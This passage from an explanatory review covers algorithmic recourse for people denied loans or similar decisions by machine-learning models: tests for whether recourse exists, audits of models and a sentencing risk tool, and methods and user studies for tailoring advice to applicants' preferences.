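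| What the model uses | Accuracy | Gap in average cost between groups | Largest individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features and the protected attribute | 89.5% | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| All features except the protected attribute | 89.5% | 0.57 | 2.11 |
| Only features the attribute doesn't affect | 67.3% | 0.18 | 0 |
| Those features, plus background terms for the others | 89.5% | 0.77 | 0 |

Leaving out the protected attribute made almost no difference, because the other features still reflected its effects. Using only unaffected features removed the individual gaps but lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. The last model avoided that loss by replacing each affected feature with its background term, the part that the protected attribute did not cause. But it used the true background terms, which a real lender can't observe and would have to estimate. It also had the largest gap between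 groups, so individual fairness did not produce equal group averages in this test.

The researchers also applied their measures to the Adult data, using a causal graph from earlier papers. The model did not use sex, age or nationality directly. They compared 80 people with their twins in the other groups and found an average difference in cost of 24.32. The largest difference, 61.53, was for an older woman from outside the US who worked 25 hours a week without pay. The recommendation for her was to work 92 hours a week, and for her twin, an older American man, it was to get a professional degree and work in the private sector.

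The size of that gap depends heavily on the units. The woman's cost was 67, exactly the increase in her weekly hours, while the man's was 5.5 because the dataset counts education in a few levels. A scale that treated a professional degree as harder to get would shrink or even reverse the gap. The difference in advice is more informative, although the suggested 92 hours a week also reflects the lack of a realistic personal range for working time in the search.

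Changing the model is not always the best remedy. In the example with two income distributions, a lender could equalize recourse perfectly only by approving or denying everyone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider subsidies instead. People far below the threshold in the more spread-out group receive a fixed payment that is too small to change any of the lender's decisions. The payment reduces that group's average shortfall from twice the other group's to about 1.15 times. It also moves the cost of fairer recourse from the lender to whoever funds the subsidy.

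## When no permitted change leads to approval

A search may find no plan because it missed a permitted change that would lead to approval, in which case the applicant needs a better search. If no such change exists, she needs a different kind of help.

Kothari and colleagues ran DiCE on people denied by a model they had trained on HELOC, the home equity dataset. The model was XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees. DiCE found nothing for 42.7% of these people. Almost half of them (21.1% of everyone denied) did have a permitted change that would have worked, while the other 21.6% had none. An applicant who got the error message therefore couldn't tell from it whether to keep trying.

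They argue that a program checking for recourse should give one of three answers:

- **Yes**, with a permitted change that brings approval.
- **No**, with a proof that the model denies the person after every permitted change.
- **No answer**, if the search stopped early or returned a change that breaks a limit.

If a search finds a permitted change that leads to approval, anyone can verify it by running the model once on the new profile. Showing that no such change exists requires either a mathematical proof or testing every permitted change.

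### When a linear model leaves everyone an option

Ustun and colleagues prove general results about linear classifiers. If people can change every feature and the model approves at least one profile, everyone has recourse, because a person with profile x can reach any approved profile x′ by taking the action x′ − x. This proof requires that people can change each feature from any value to any other, so the proof fails for a feature like having a doctorate. If a model uses only immutable features, nobody it denies has recourse.

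If features have no bounds, one actionable feature that counts in the score is enough to reach approval. Each extra unit adds the same number of points, so a large enough change makes up any shortfall. In the worked example, an applicant who was 2,000 points short could get approved by earning $1 million more, which is correct but useless to her.

If all features have bounds and at least one is immutable, some people may have no recourse. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for each of three things that anyone can do, subtracts two points for a past default, and requires three points for approval. An applicant with a past default can never have more than one point.

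An immutable feature doesn't always have this effect. If that lender required only one point, people with a past default could still qualify by doing all three things. In a score like this, everyone has recourse if the worst values of the immutable features, combined with the best values of the other features, still reach the threshold.

Whether any permitted change leads to approval depends on the bounds, so Ustun and colleagues recommend loose bounds for audits. With loose bounds, a model can appear to offer recourse even when the changes required are drastic, but those cases have high costs and are easy to spot.

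### Adding up the largest gains

For one person and a linear score, the test is simple addition. For each feature, take the end of the range that gives the most points:

**highest reachable score = current score + Σ max (w_j a_j)**

Here w_j is the feature's weight, and a_j can be any permitted change to the feature. The applicant with 42 points can gain 8 points from income, 9 from debt and 5 from a smaller loan. The total is 22 points and she needs 18, so a plan exists.

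If her employer freezes her pay, the remaining changes can add only 14 points. She can reach 56 at most, so no search will find a plan. If her brother then agrees to be her guarantor, the available points rise to 26. The lowest-cost plan is to add him and pay off $2,000 of debt, which gives 12 + 6 = 18 points at a cost of 1.4.

Ustun and colleagues prove that their integer program gives the same yes-or-no answer as this test if its grid includes both ends of every range. The grid with $4,000 steps failed because it left out the largest debt payment she could make.

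When rules link features, passing the test no longer proves that a plan exists. With the applicant's original ranges and only $3,000 in savings, for example, the sum is still 22, but she can gain only 17 points. Failing the test still proves that no plan exists, because linked rules can only remove options.

### Listing every reachable profile

Addition doesn't work for a random forest or a neural network. Kothari and colleagues instead list every profile the person could reach, which they call the reachable set:

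**R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}**

Their program builds the set as follows:

1. Start with the person's current profile.
2. Use an integer-programming solver to find the smallest permitted change not yet on the list.
3. Add the resulting profile and ban that change.
4. Repeat until the solver proves that no changes are left.

The program then runs the model on each profile. If the model approves any of them, the program answers "yes", even if the list is incomplete. If the model denies every profile, the program answers "no" if the list is complete and abstains otherwise.

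For the applicant with frozen pay and no guarantor, the list has 24 profiles, which combine four debt levels with six loan amounts in steps of $1,000. All score 56 or less. A lender using a neural network could get an equally certain answer by running the network on each of the 24 profiles.

The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of features. To keep the lists manageable, the program divides the features into groups that no rule connects and lists each group separately. With a possible raise, the applicant has 120 profiles, but the program stores only 15 values: 5 incomes, 4 debt levels and 6 loan amounts. If a savings limit links debt and the loan, the program has to list combinations of the two.

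The set depends on the person's limits, not on the model, so a lender can build it once and use it to test every model it is considering. The method's main restriction is that each feature must have a limited number of values, so Kothari and colleagues converted amounts such as monthly income into bands. Sampling could extend the method to continuous features, but it would give a probability instead of a proof.

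Sometimes the set of profiles an applicant can reach is enough to show that she has recourse, without running the model. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers who repaid, and 50 of them have profiles she could reach. Any model that wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 50, so she has recourse. This shortcut needs a dataset large enough to contain many profiles within her reach.

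### Forbidden advice and missed options

Kothari and colleagues used reachable sets to check DiCE and AR, the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues. The table gives percentages of the people each model denied. "Forbidden" means the recommendation broke a limit, and "missed" means the method returned nothing although a permitted change would have led to approval. AR works only with the linear model, logistic regression.

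| Dataset | Model | No recourse | AR: forbidden | AR: missed | DiCE: forbidden | DiCE: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.1% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 22.3% | – | – | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.3% | – | – | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 7.1% | – | – | 23.1% | 0.0% |
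| German Credit | Random forest | 28.6% | – | – | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 40.7% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5% | – | – | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2% | – | – | 57.7% | 2.3% |

Recommending a forbidden change is the worse failure because nobody notices it. On HELOC, AR returned a recommendation for 85.9% of the people denied by logistic regression, but only 77.8% had any recourse, so at least 8.1% got a plan that could not work. In the last row, by contrast, almost everyone denied by the forest had a real option, yet DiCE gave more than half of them an impossible one.

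These results also qualify the earlier finding that 99% of people in HELOC appeared to have recourse under simple limits. According to the paper's text, those limits included the direction of change, but the detailed results show 99.9% without direction limits and 85.9% with them.

The figures in the "no recourse" column depend on which limits the researchers chose. They intended to use only limits that nobody could dispute, but on German Credit they froze the loan amount and the repayment period. Ustun and colleagues let both change on the same dataset, and many applicants could presumably ask for a smaller loan. Unfreezing these features could lower the German Credit figures but not raise them.

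### Checking whole regions

Even if a lender checks everyone in its data for recourse, its model may still leave future applicants without any. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead check regions, which are entire groups of possible people. They call a region confined if nobody in it has recourse and responsive if everybody does, though many regions are neither. Their method, ReVer, describes confined regions as boxes with a lower and an upper bound for each feature.

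ReVer relies on a kind of proof that also works for one person. Let d be the applicant's debt reduction and l her loan reduction, in thousands of dollars, with no raise and no guarantor. She needs

**3d + l ≥ 18**

but her limits are d ≤ 3 and l ≤ 5. Multiplying the first limit by 3 and adding the second gives

**3d + l ≤ 14**

The two statements can't both be true, so no plan can get her approved. The multipliers, 3 and 1, are called a Farkas certificate. Farkas' lemma, a result in linear optimization, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

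The same multipliers can cover many people. Suppose the applicant's limits apply to everyone who earns at most $41,000, owes at least $10,000, has at most three years of credit history and no guarantor, and wants at least $20,000. The best-placed person in this box has 44 points and can reach 58, so the whole box is confined. Extending the box to incomes of $42,000 would include someone who could reach 60.

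ReVer searches for the largest confined box and its certificate at the same time. Farkas' lemma applies only to continuous quantities, so in principle ReVer needs a separate certificate for every combination of yes-or-no and whole-number feature values, and HELOC has more than 2⁴² combinations. Lawless and colleagues prove that, for many common types of limits, treating these features as continuous doesn't change the answer, which reduces the number of certificates for HELOC to four. ReVer took less than five seconds per region on average.

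They tested it on two credit datasets and one for detecting automated Twitter accounts. Each region contained all possible people with a given combination of immutable features, such as age and number of dependents. The last column shows how often everyone checked in the training data had recourse, even though the region also contained possible people without it.

| Dataset | Regions | Responsive | Confined | Mixed | Wrongly cleared by training data |
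|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 155 | 54.2% | 0.0% | 45.8% | 37.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Twitter accounts | 20 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |

Some of these possible people may never apply. In held-out data, the researchers found that the training check had missed a real case in only 1.9% of HELOC regions and 3.1% of Give Me Some Credit regions, but in 15.0% of regions for Twitter accounts. These rates rose on all three datasets when the training data contained too many people likely to get a favorable outcome. A lender's records can have this bias because the lender sees repayment only from people it approved.

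ReVer needs the model but no personal data, so outsiders can audit a published formula. Lawless and colleagues used it to audit Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which predicts reoffending. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), the instrument's scores run from 0 to 18, and the state formally introduced it in July 2020. Under the Pennsylvania Code, a score below 5 means low risk, a category that contains about 18% of offenders.

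The audit froze age and gender and let everything else change, including criminal record. It tested whether some groups could never count as low risk, whatever their record, rather than searching for advice, since nobody can undo a conviction. ReVer found two confined regions, and Lawless and colleagues give men aged 21 to 25 as an example. Ustun and colleagues had argued for this kind of check in 2019, reasoning that if clearing a defendant's criminal history would not change a high-risk prediction, the prediction may be based on age alone.

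The practical effect is smaller than the finding may suggest. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation* section, a low or high score adds the note "Additional Information Recommended" to the sentencing form, while a typical score adds nothing. The information is usually a pre-sentence report that can help a judge consider an alternative sentence. A 23-year-old man with a minimal record can't score low enough to get that note, but the score doesn't set his sentence.

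ReVer works only with linear models, and its boxes can be a clumsy description when there are many of them. A model developer could act on two boxes but would struggle to make sense of 100, and the researchers found at least 100 confined boxes among all plausible people on each of the three datasets.

### Measuring how far people have to move

A model can offer everyone recourse and still demand too much. To measure this, Ustun and colleagues use the maximum percentile shift:

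**cost(a; x) = max |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|**

Q_j gives a value's percentile in the population as a number from 0 to 1. The cost of a plan is the largest percentile shift it makes in any one feature. A plan that moves someone from the 45th to the 55th percentile of income and from the 60th to the 45th percentile of debt has a cost of 0.15. If the lowest possible cost is 0.25, every plan that leads to approval must shift at least one feature by at least 25 percentile points.

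The measure also lets an auditor run the search once, allowing shifts of up to 99 percentiles, and then count how many people need more than 50 or 90. With most other cost measures, each limit would require a separate audit. But changing six features by 20 percentiles each has the same cost as changing one by 20, so the measure is better suited to audits than to advising applicants.

Ustun and colleagues used it to audit models that predict credit card default, with data on 30,000 people. They trained nine logistic regression models with different strengths of regularization, a penalty on large weights that here pushed some weights to zero. The strength made little difference to accuracy. With weak regularization, everyone had recourse. Stronger regularization removed actionable features from the model, which left some people with no recourse and raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20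 to 0.39. The median covers only people who still had recourse, so it understates the harm.

The paired search that tests for protected attributes can also find the cause of missing recourse. In this case, the cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. The researchers argue that a routine technical choice can reduce recourse without noticeably changing the error rate, though they don't claim that regularization generally reduces recourse.

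A second audit used 150,000 records from Give Me Some Credit. The researchers trained one model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35, to imitate a lender with little data on young borrowers. Both models approved 10% of people. Among young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. The differences in other age groups were smaller.

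For one 28-year-old, the number of options fell from four to one. The applicant lost less than this suggests, because one of the changes listed under the first model was an extra payment 60 to 89 days late. The search had allowed the number of late payments to rise or fall.

### What a lender can do

When the applicant's pay is frozen and she has no guarantor, she is four points short of approval even if she changes her other features as far as her ranges allow. Telling her that the pay freeze is the reason would be misleading, because relaxing any one of several limits would be enough for approval. The table uses steps of $1,000.

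| Limit relaxed | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Income can rise to $42,000 | Earn $2,000 more, pay off $3,000 of debt, borrow $5,000 less | 1.3 |
| Debt can fall to $5,000 | Pay off $5,000 of debt, borrow $3,000 less | 1.3 |
| A guarantor is possible | Find a guarantor, pay off $2,000 of debt | 1.4 |
| The loan can fall to $11,000 | Pay off $3,000 of debt, borrow $9,000 less | 1.5 |
| She can wait a year | Pay off $3,000 of debt, borrow $5,000 less | 1.1, plus the wait |

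The lender should show her the whole list and relax a limit only if she agrees. She may have said she needs at least $15,000 because nothing cheaper would do, and a plan with an $11,000 loan would then be another piece of advice she can't follow.

Outside help can also supply the four points she is missing. A charity could give her $4,000 toward the purchase, but about $1,340 toward her debt would have the same effect, because each $1,000 of debt lowers her score by three points and each $1,000 of the loan lowers it by only one. A public guarantee scheme would help even more if the lender accepted it as a guarantor.

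If many applicants have no permitted change that leads to approval, the lender should examine the model. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing "ever defaulted" with "recently defaulted", so that a default eventually stops counting. Applicants still can't remove it directly, so the lender has to tell them how long to wait.

Choosing another model can give more people recourse without making predictions less accurate. On HELOC, the random forest left 31.3% of denied people without recourse and XGBoost left 22.3%, although they were almost equally good at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Kothari and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, which was 0.785 for the forest and 0.788 for XGBoost.

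On Give Me Some Credit, the forest left only 0.2% without recourse, compared with 16.5% for XGBoost, but its AUC was lower, at 0.793 against 0.844. A lender would have to decide whether to accept the lower accuracy so that more applicants have recourse.

### Reasons to keep features that nobody can change

The simplest way to guarantee recourse is to remove every immutable feature, but this can make a model less accurate. Kothari and colleagues give a made-up example with 150 people and two yes-or-no features: whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Neither can change from yes to no. The most accurate model denies only the 42 people with a yes for both. None of them can do anything to get approved, although 15 would repay. Approving all 42 would raise the number of errors from 48 to 60.

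Immutable features also make a model harder to manipulate. A spammer can easily change the wording of a post but not the age of an account. Kothari and colleagues accept that content moderation models should sometimes give predictions that people can't change, but argue that lending and hiring models should respond at least somewhat to what applicants do.

Ustun and colleagues warn that helping borrowers get approved can also hurt them if it doesn't improve their ability to repay. A guarantor adds 12 points to the applicant's score but doesn't raise her income, and if she defaults, her brother has to pay.

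These are good reasons to keep some immutable features, but they don't justify giving one so much weight that nothing else can make up for it. A lender can keep a record of past defaults and still let applicants offset it with lower debt or a longer run of payments on time. The accuracy argument also depends on the lender's data being right about the people it turns down. Lenders observe repayment only for loans they make, so someone with no route to approval can never produce the evidence that would correct the model.

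## Asking applicants what they can change

A lender's records don't show that an applicant's employer has frozen her pay or that her brother would act as her guarantor. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes someone whose spending is high because of large medical bills from a recent illness. A recourse method that works from the loan file alone could easily advise this person to spend less each month, so the obvious remedy is to ask applicants what they can change.

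The lender can ask the applicant before the search what she could change and how hard it would be. It can also show her plans afterwards and let her choose between, reject or adjust them. Asking first keeps impossible plans from appearing, but she has to guess which of her circumstances will matter. Seeing a concrete plan may remind her of an obstacle she forgot to mention, though she may need several rounds to reach a plan that suits her.

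*Follow the Herd* (Madaan and Bedathur, 2026) proposes modeling how past users' data changed over time instead of asking applicants what they can change. It assumes that common paths are easier to follow. Such a method needs records of the same people over time, and what most people do is a poor guide for the person with medical bills. De Toni and colleagues add that people apply for a loan only a few times in their lives, so a lender can't learn one person's preferences from past behavior.

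### Scoring difficulty before the search

Budde and colleagues consider three ways of asking in advance, each more detailed than the last:

- The applicant marks each feature as possible or impossible for her to change.
- She also ranks the possible ones from easiest to hardest.
- Instead of ranking them, she gives each one a difficulty score.

None of these requires her to put a number on how hard it would be to get a $1,000 raise. The marks become hard constraints, and iCARMA's formula turns the ranks or scores into weights on each change in the cost function.

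Suppose the applicant with 42 points rules out a guarantor. She gives debt a difficulty of 1, a smaller loan 2 and a higher income 3. If the weights rise in equal steps from 1 to 7, debt gets a weight of 1, the loan 4 and income 7. The search multiplies the original cost of each change by its weight.

| Change | Original cost | Weight | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $9,000 more | 0.9 | 7 | 6.3 |
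| Pay off $6,000 of debt | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Borrow $18,000 less | 1.8 | 4 | 7.2 |

Without personal ranges, the advice changes from earning $9,000 more to paying off $6,000 of debt, which is the advice the applicant would have wanted.

With the same scores and the ranges set earlier, the plan is still to earn $4,000 more, pay off $3,000 of debt and borrow $1,000 less. She can pay off at most $3,000 of debt, which gives her 9 of the 18 points she needs. Each further point adds 0.35 to the total the search minimizes if it comes from income and 0.4 if it comes from a smaller loan, so the search uses the full $4,000 raise before reducing the loan.

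That result is close, and it depends on a setting she never sees. If the developer chooses a curve instead of a straight line (α = 2 in the formula), the weight on the loan falls from 4 to 2.5. Each point gained through the loan then adds only 0.25 to the total that the search minimizes, and the best plan is to pay off $3,000 of debt, borrow $5,000 less and earn $2,000 more. The raise she needs is half what it was, although her answers haven't changed. Budde and colleagues suggest choosing such settings to work well across a broad population, but those may not suit her.

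The formula also measures each score against the score the person gave their hardest change. If two people can change only debt and income, and one rates their difficulty as 1 and 2 while the other rates it as 1 and 4, both get weights of 1 and 7. The first person's slight preference therefore counts as much as the second person's strong one.

For the same reason, a high score can't be used to mean "impossible". Within her ranges, the applicant can gain only 14 points from debt and the loan together. Even if income had a weight of 1,000, the search would still return a plan with a $2,000 raise, because no plan works without one.

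### Dividing up the effort

Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023), in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, let people say how they would like to divide the effort between features. Their method, UP-AR, accepts three kinds of preference:

- shares for numerical features, which add up to 1, such as 0.8 for debt and 0.2 for the loan amount
- lower and upper bounds for any feature
- a ranking of categorical features, such as finding a guarantor before a co-applicant

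A share has a different effect from a weight. With weights of 1 on debt and 4 on the loan, the search puts all the effort into debt, since that takes the least effort overall. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and no personal ranges, the applicant would pay off about $5,150 of debt and borrow about $2,600 less. Her total effort rises from 1.2 to 1.29, but she gets the mix she prefers.

UP-AR builds a plan in small steps and uses the model's gradient to decide whether each feature should go up or down. At every step, it decides at random which features to change. The probability of changing feature i is

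**e^(z_i / τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j / τ), where z_i = preferred share ÷ cost of the next step**

A step is more likely to be chosen if the person prefers it or if it is easy. The developer sets τ, and a higher value makes the probabilities more equal.

For the applicant, the next $1,000 of change has a cost of 0.2 if it is made to her debt and 0.1 if it is made to the loan, so z is 4 for debt and 2 for the loan. With τ = 1, debt has an 88% chance of changing and the loan 12%. On average, 94% of her effort is then spent on changing her debt, although she asked for 80%. With τ = 2, that share is 84%. The shares she states are only a target, and how close the plan comes to them depends partly on how τ is set.

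A search that moves in small steps can leave a plan with more changes than it needs, especially if it adds a guarantor late. In one of the paper's examples, the first stage cut a loan from $1,940 to $1,040, shortened it from 18 months to 8 and added a guarantor. A second stage then undid earlier steps as long as the model still approved the loan, stopping at $1,540 and 12 months.

In the paper's main example, three people have identical loan applications but different preferences. AR, the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues, gives all three the same advice.

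| | Preferred shares: period, amount | Guarantor possible? | Loan period | Loan amount | Guarantor in the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current application | – | – | 30 months | $8,072 | No |
| AR, for everyone | – | – | 25 months | $5,669 | Yes |
| UP-AR, Alice | 0.8, 0.2 | Yes | 20 months | $7,372 | Yes |
| UP-AR, Bob | 0.8, 0.2 | No | 10 months | $6,472 | No |
| UP-AR, Chris | 0.2, 0.8 | Yes | 27 months | $5,272 | Yes |

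Alice keeps most of her loan and Chris keeps most of his time, as they asked. Bob's plan is less convincing because, leaving interest aside, it raises his monthly repayment from about $269 under his original application to about $647. He said he would rather shorten the loan than shrink it, but nobody asked what he could afford each month. Preferences about single features don't capture a limit like that, just as separate ranges didn't for the applicant's savings.

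Yetukuri and colleagues also drew preferred shares at random for applicants in the German Credit dataset. UP-AR's root mean square error against the requested shares was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for AR. This measure counts large misses more heavily. AR doesn't take such preferences as input, so the test confirms that UP-AR responds to them but doesn't show that it does so better than another method designed to use them.

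Yetukuri and colleagues asked 40 students and employees what they would expect from a bank that had refused them a loan. Of these, 60% wanted to score the possible actions, and 30% wanted several lists of suggestions. However, the respondents were judging a description and had not tried to score anything.

### Learning from choices

De Toni and colleagues doubt that people can express their preferences in numbers. Their method, PEAR, shows a person a few complete plans and infers the costs from which one they pick:

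1. The program begins with a probability distribution over cost weights, based on people in general.
2. It shows two to four plans and the person picks one.
3. It makes the weights that would explain this choice more probable and the others less probable.
4. After a set number of questions, it searches for the plan with the lowest expected cost.

Between questions, the program simulates the person completing the first action of the chosen plan, so that it also learns what they would prefer after that action.

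People don't always pick the plan that is best for them, so PEAR can treat each choice as a clue instead of a fact. The probability that someone picks plan I from a set is

**e^(−λ cost(I)) / Σ e^(−λ cost)**

where the sum covers all the plans in the set. The larger λ is, the more reliably people pick the cheapest plan.

Suppose the program starts with equal probabilities that the applicant's weight on income is 1 or 7. Her weight on debt is 1 either way. The program offers her a choice between earning $9,000 more and paying off $6,000 of debt, and she picks paying off the debt. With λ = 1, someone with a weight of 7 on income would make this choice 99% of the time. Someone with a weight of 1 would make it 43% of the time, because the two plans would be almost equally hard. The probability that her weight is 7 therefore rises from 50% to 70%. Another answer like this would raise it to about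 85%.

A person's choice between two plans that both consist mainly of paying off debt would reveal little about income. PEAR therefore looks for a set of plans in which the one the person would pick is likely to suit them well, given the remaining uncertainty about them. Finding the best set takes too long, so the program builds the set one plan at a time.

PEAR's costs can also depend on other features, since a manager may find it easier to get a raise than a junior employee does. The cost of changing feature k from s_k to s′_k is

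**w_k |s′_k − s_k| + Σ_j w_jk s_j**

The sum covers the features that make this change easier or harder, so the order of the actions can affect the total cost. De Toni and colleagues give an example with two features that both start at 1, where the first affects the cost of changing the second. The weights are 1 for the first feature, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the link between them. Raising both features to 2 costs 3.5 if the first is changed first and 2.5 if it is changed last.

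To measure how much the questions help, De Toni and colleagues compared each plan with the one PEAR would find if it knew how much effort each change took the person. They scaled the difference in effort, called regret, so that 1 is the result with no questions and 0 is the ideal. After ten questions on the Adult data, regret was about 0.09 with four plans per question and users who always picked the easiest. With two plans and less consistent users, it was about 0.40. On Give Me Some Credit, the figures were 0.15 and 0.45. Ten questions therefore removed between 55% and 91% of the avoidable effort.

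The next table compares PEAR's results after ten questions to the less consistent users with those of two methods that use no questions. FARE's search is similar to PEAR's but favors short plans. CSCF is a genetic search that uses average costs.

| Method | Adult: validity | Adult: cost | Give Me Some Credit: validity | Give Me Some Credit: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR | 100% | 147 | 89% | 100 |
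| FARE | 90% | 286 | 86% | 162 |
| CSCF | 78% | 154 | 57% | 101 |

CSCF's costs look nearly as low as PEAR's, but they appear to cover only the people for whom it found a plan, and it failed to find one for many more people than PEAR did.

All the users were simulated. Their preferences came from a mixture of bell curves, the same form PEAR assumes at the start, and their choices followed the rules the program assumes. Real applicants may have less stable preferences, and they may tire of reading, since ten questions with four plans each means considering 40 plans.

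PEAR also doesn't let applicants answer "none of these". If every plan includes a guarantor, an applicant who can't find one still has to pick a plan, and the program treats her choice as information about how difficult each change is for her. Budde and colleagues criticize earlier work on personal preferences because learning how difficult changes are for someone doesn't keep impossible ones out of the plan. They would have people first mark the features they can't change, then use their choices or comments on actual plans to fill in the rest.

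### Interactive tools and the people who tried them

Other tools let applicants edit the limits directly and search again. *GAM Coach* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents one that runs in a web browser. Users say which values they could reach and how hard each feature is to change, then refine their plans over several rounds. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports that participants in GAM Coach's user study found the tool useful and usable, and preferred personalized plans to the default ones. But because users could change everything, some got plans that seemed to make no sense, which confused them.

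In *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) tested whether more guidance would help. Their guided interface shows one plan at a time. The user rates the plan, says how achievable each change would be and can set limits only on the features the plan would change. The program learns from these answers before proposing another plan. The comparison interface, modeled on *GAM Coach*, can show several plans and lets users restrict any of 31 features, but it doesn't learn from users.

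Twelve people tried both interfaces while playing fictional loan applicants. None of the differences in their ratings was statistically significant, but a study this small could have missed real differences. In their comments, one participant liked being able to express preferences in more detail in the exploratory interface but found it slow and confusing. Others enjoyed having more plans and more control. Participants valued the freedom to experiment, but none used it in elaborate ways.

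A larger study, *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024), separated hard limits from difficulty weights. Thirty people, 26 of them men, played applicants rejected by Lending Club, an online lender. They used four versions of a tool built on DiCE: no controls, limits only, weights only, and both. With limits, they could freeze a feature, set a range or exclude categories. Each participant tried every version with two applicants and could run up to five searches for each.

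Participants found a plan they considered useful in 55 of 60 tasks with limits (92%), 54 of 60 with weights (90%) and 57 of 60 with both (95%), so the gaps are tiny. Ratings of the plans didn't differ significantly between limits and weights.

Weights increased mental demand and effort, while limits reduced frustration. When both were available, participants used limits about as often as before but set fewer and smaller weights. In interviews, 23 of the 30 participants questioned how weights affected the result. One had given some features a weight of 10, and the tool changed them anyway. Soft constraints allow such changes, but the participant had evidently expected the weight to lock those features.

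The tool may have made this worse by putting the weights under the heading "Features to prioritize", although a higher weight made a feature less likely to change. Someone could reasonably think the heading meant the features that should change first. If the applicant with 42 points reversed her scores for this reason, income would get a weight of 1 and debt a weight of 7. Without ranges, the search would again return a $9,000 increase in income, the change she finds hardest.

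Most respondents to the earlier survey liked the idea of scoring actions, but people who had to set weights often didn't know what they were doing. Still, 11 participants liked how quick weights were, and half the group preferred having both weights and limits. Limits are the better choice for a lender that wants to offer only one, because an applicant can check at a glance whether a plan stays within them.

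Fourteen participants also said they would want to interact with the system however well it could personalize its advice. One explained that they would still wonder whether a better option existed, which an applicant cannot tell from a single plan.

Participants in both studies played someone else instead of answering for themselves. The results are evidence about how easy the tools are to use, but they can't show whether real applicants know their own limits, since nobody had to carry out a plan.

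### Advice that misses a circumstance

A lender will miss something no matter how many questions it asks. Upadhyay and colleagues tested which kind of explanation works best when that happens. Participants recruited online played career counselors helping fictional students who had been turned down for an internship. Each student's résumé listed four skills, rated from zero to five stars. The participant read an explanation of the rejection, then picked up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course added one star to a skill.

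The goal was to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. Participants read that the students were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out if they lost their housing. A successful plan earned a bonus of 10 cents if it took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three.

The explanations left out the timetable, as did the logistic regression model that decided who got in, which used only the four skills. Every student needed at least three more stars, and seven combinations of courses were enough for admission. With an aligned timetable, a participant who followed the explanation finished in two semesters. With a misaligned timetable, following the explanation took three semesters, although one of the seven combinations took only two.

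The three experiments compared four kinds of explanation:

- **One counterfactual:** the nearest résumé that the model would accept.
- **Reason codes:** the three most important skills, in order. Credit scorers already give people lists like this.
- **Feature attributions:** a bar chart of how much each skill counts.
- **Two counterfactuals:** a pair of acceptable résumés, side by side.

Each participant worked with two kinds of explanation and every type of timetable. After excluding people who failed attention checks, Upadhyay and colleagues analyzed 100 participants in the first experiment, 100 in the second and 102 in the third. The third experiment added a semi-aligned timetable, in which one of the two counterfactuals took two semesters and the other took three.

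| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, semi-aligned | Semesters, misaligned | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | – | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | – | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2 | Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | – | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | – | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 | 75% |
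| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 25% |

In the first experiment, counterfactuals and reason codes led to acceptance about equally often, but counterfactuals delayed acceptance when the timetable did not suit them. Every successful plan took two or three semesters. In that condition, plans based on counterfactuals averaged 2.90 semesters, so roughly nine in ten took three, compared with about half of those based on reason codes. Most participants who saw a counterfactual copied it. Those who saw reason codes had to work out their own plan and more often took the timetable into account. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, copying it was slightly faster.

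Feature attributions contain more information than reason codes, but they didn't raise acceptance significantly and made delays a little longer in the misaligned case. Participants who saw that one skill counted for much more than the others sometimes waited a semester to study it.

Giving participants two counterfactuals increased acceptance by 16 percentage points compared with giving them reason codes. When neither counterfactual fitted the timetable, almost everyone still followed one and lost a semester. Some participants felt they had no other choice.

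The figures for delay cover only students who got in. In the third experiment, reason codes looked much faster with a misaligned timetable. But across all timetables, 28% of the plans based on reason codes failed, compared with 12% of those based on two counterfactuals. A student who is rejected again may lose more than one semester, so it isn't clear that reason codes were better overall. The first experiment is stronger evidence against counterfactuals, because acceptance was about the same and only the delay differed.

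Participants' preferences did not show which option worked better. About three-quarters of them preferred the alternative to reason codes in every experiment, including those where it led to longer delays. They liked having exact numbers. One participant who preferred reason codes said the list "feels more like advice".

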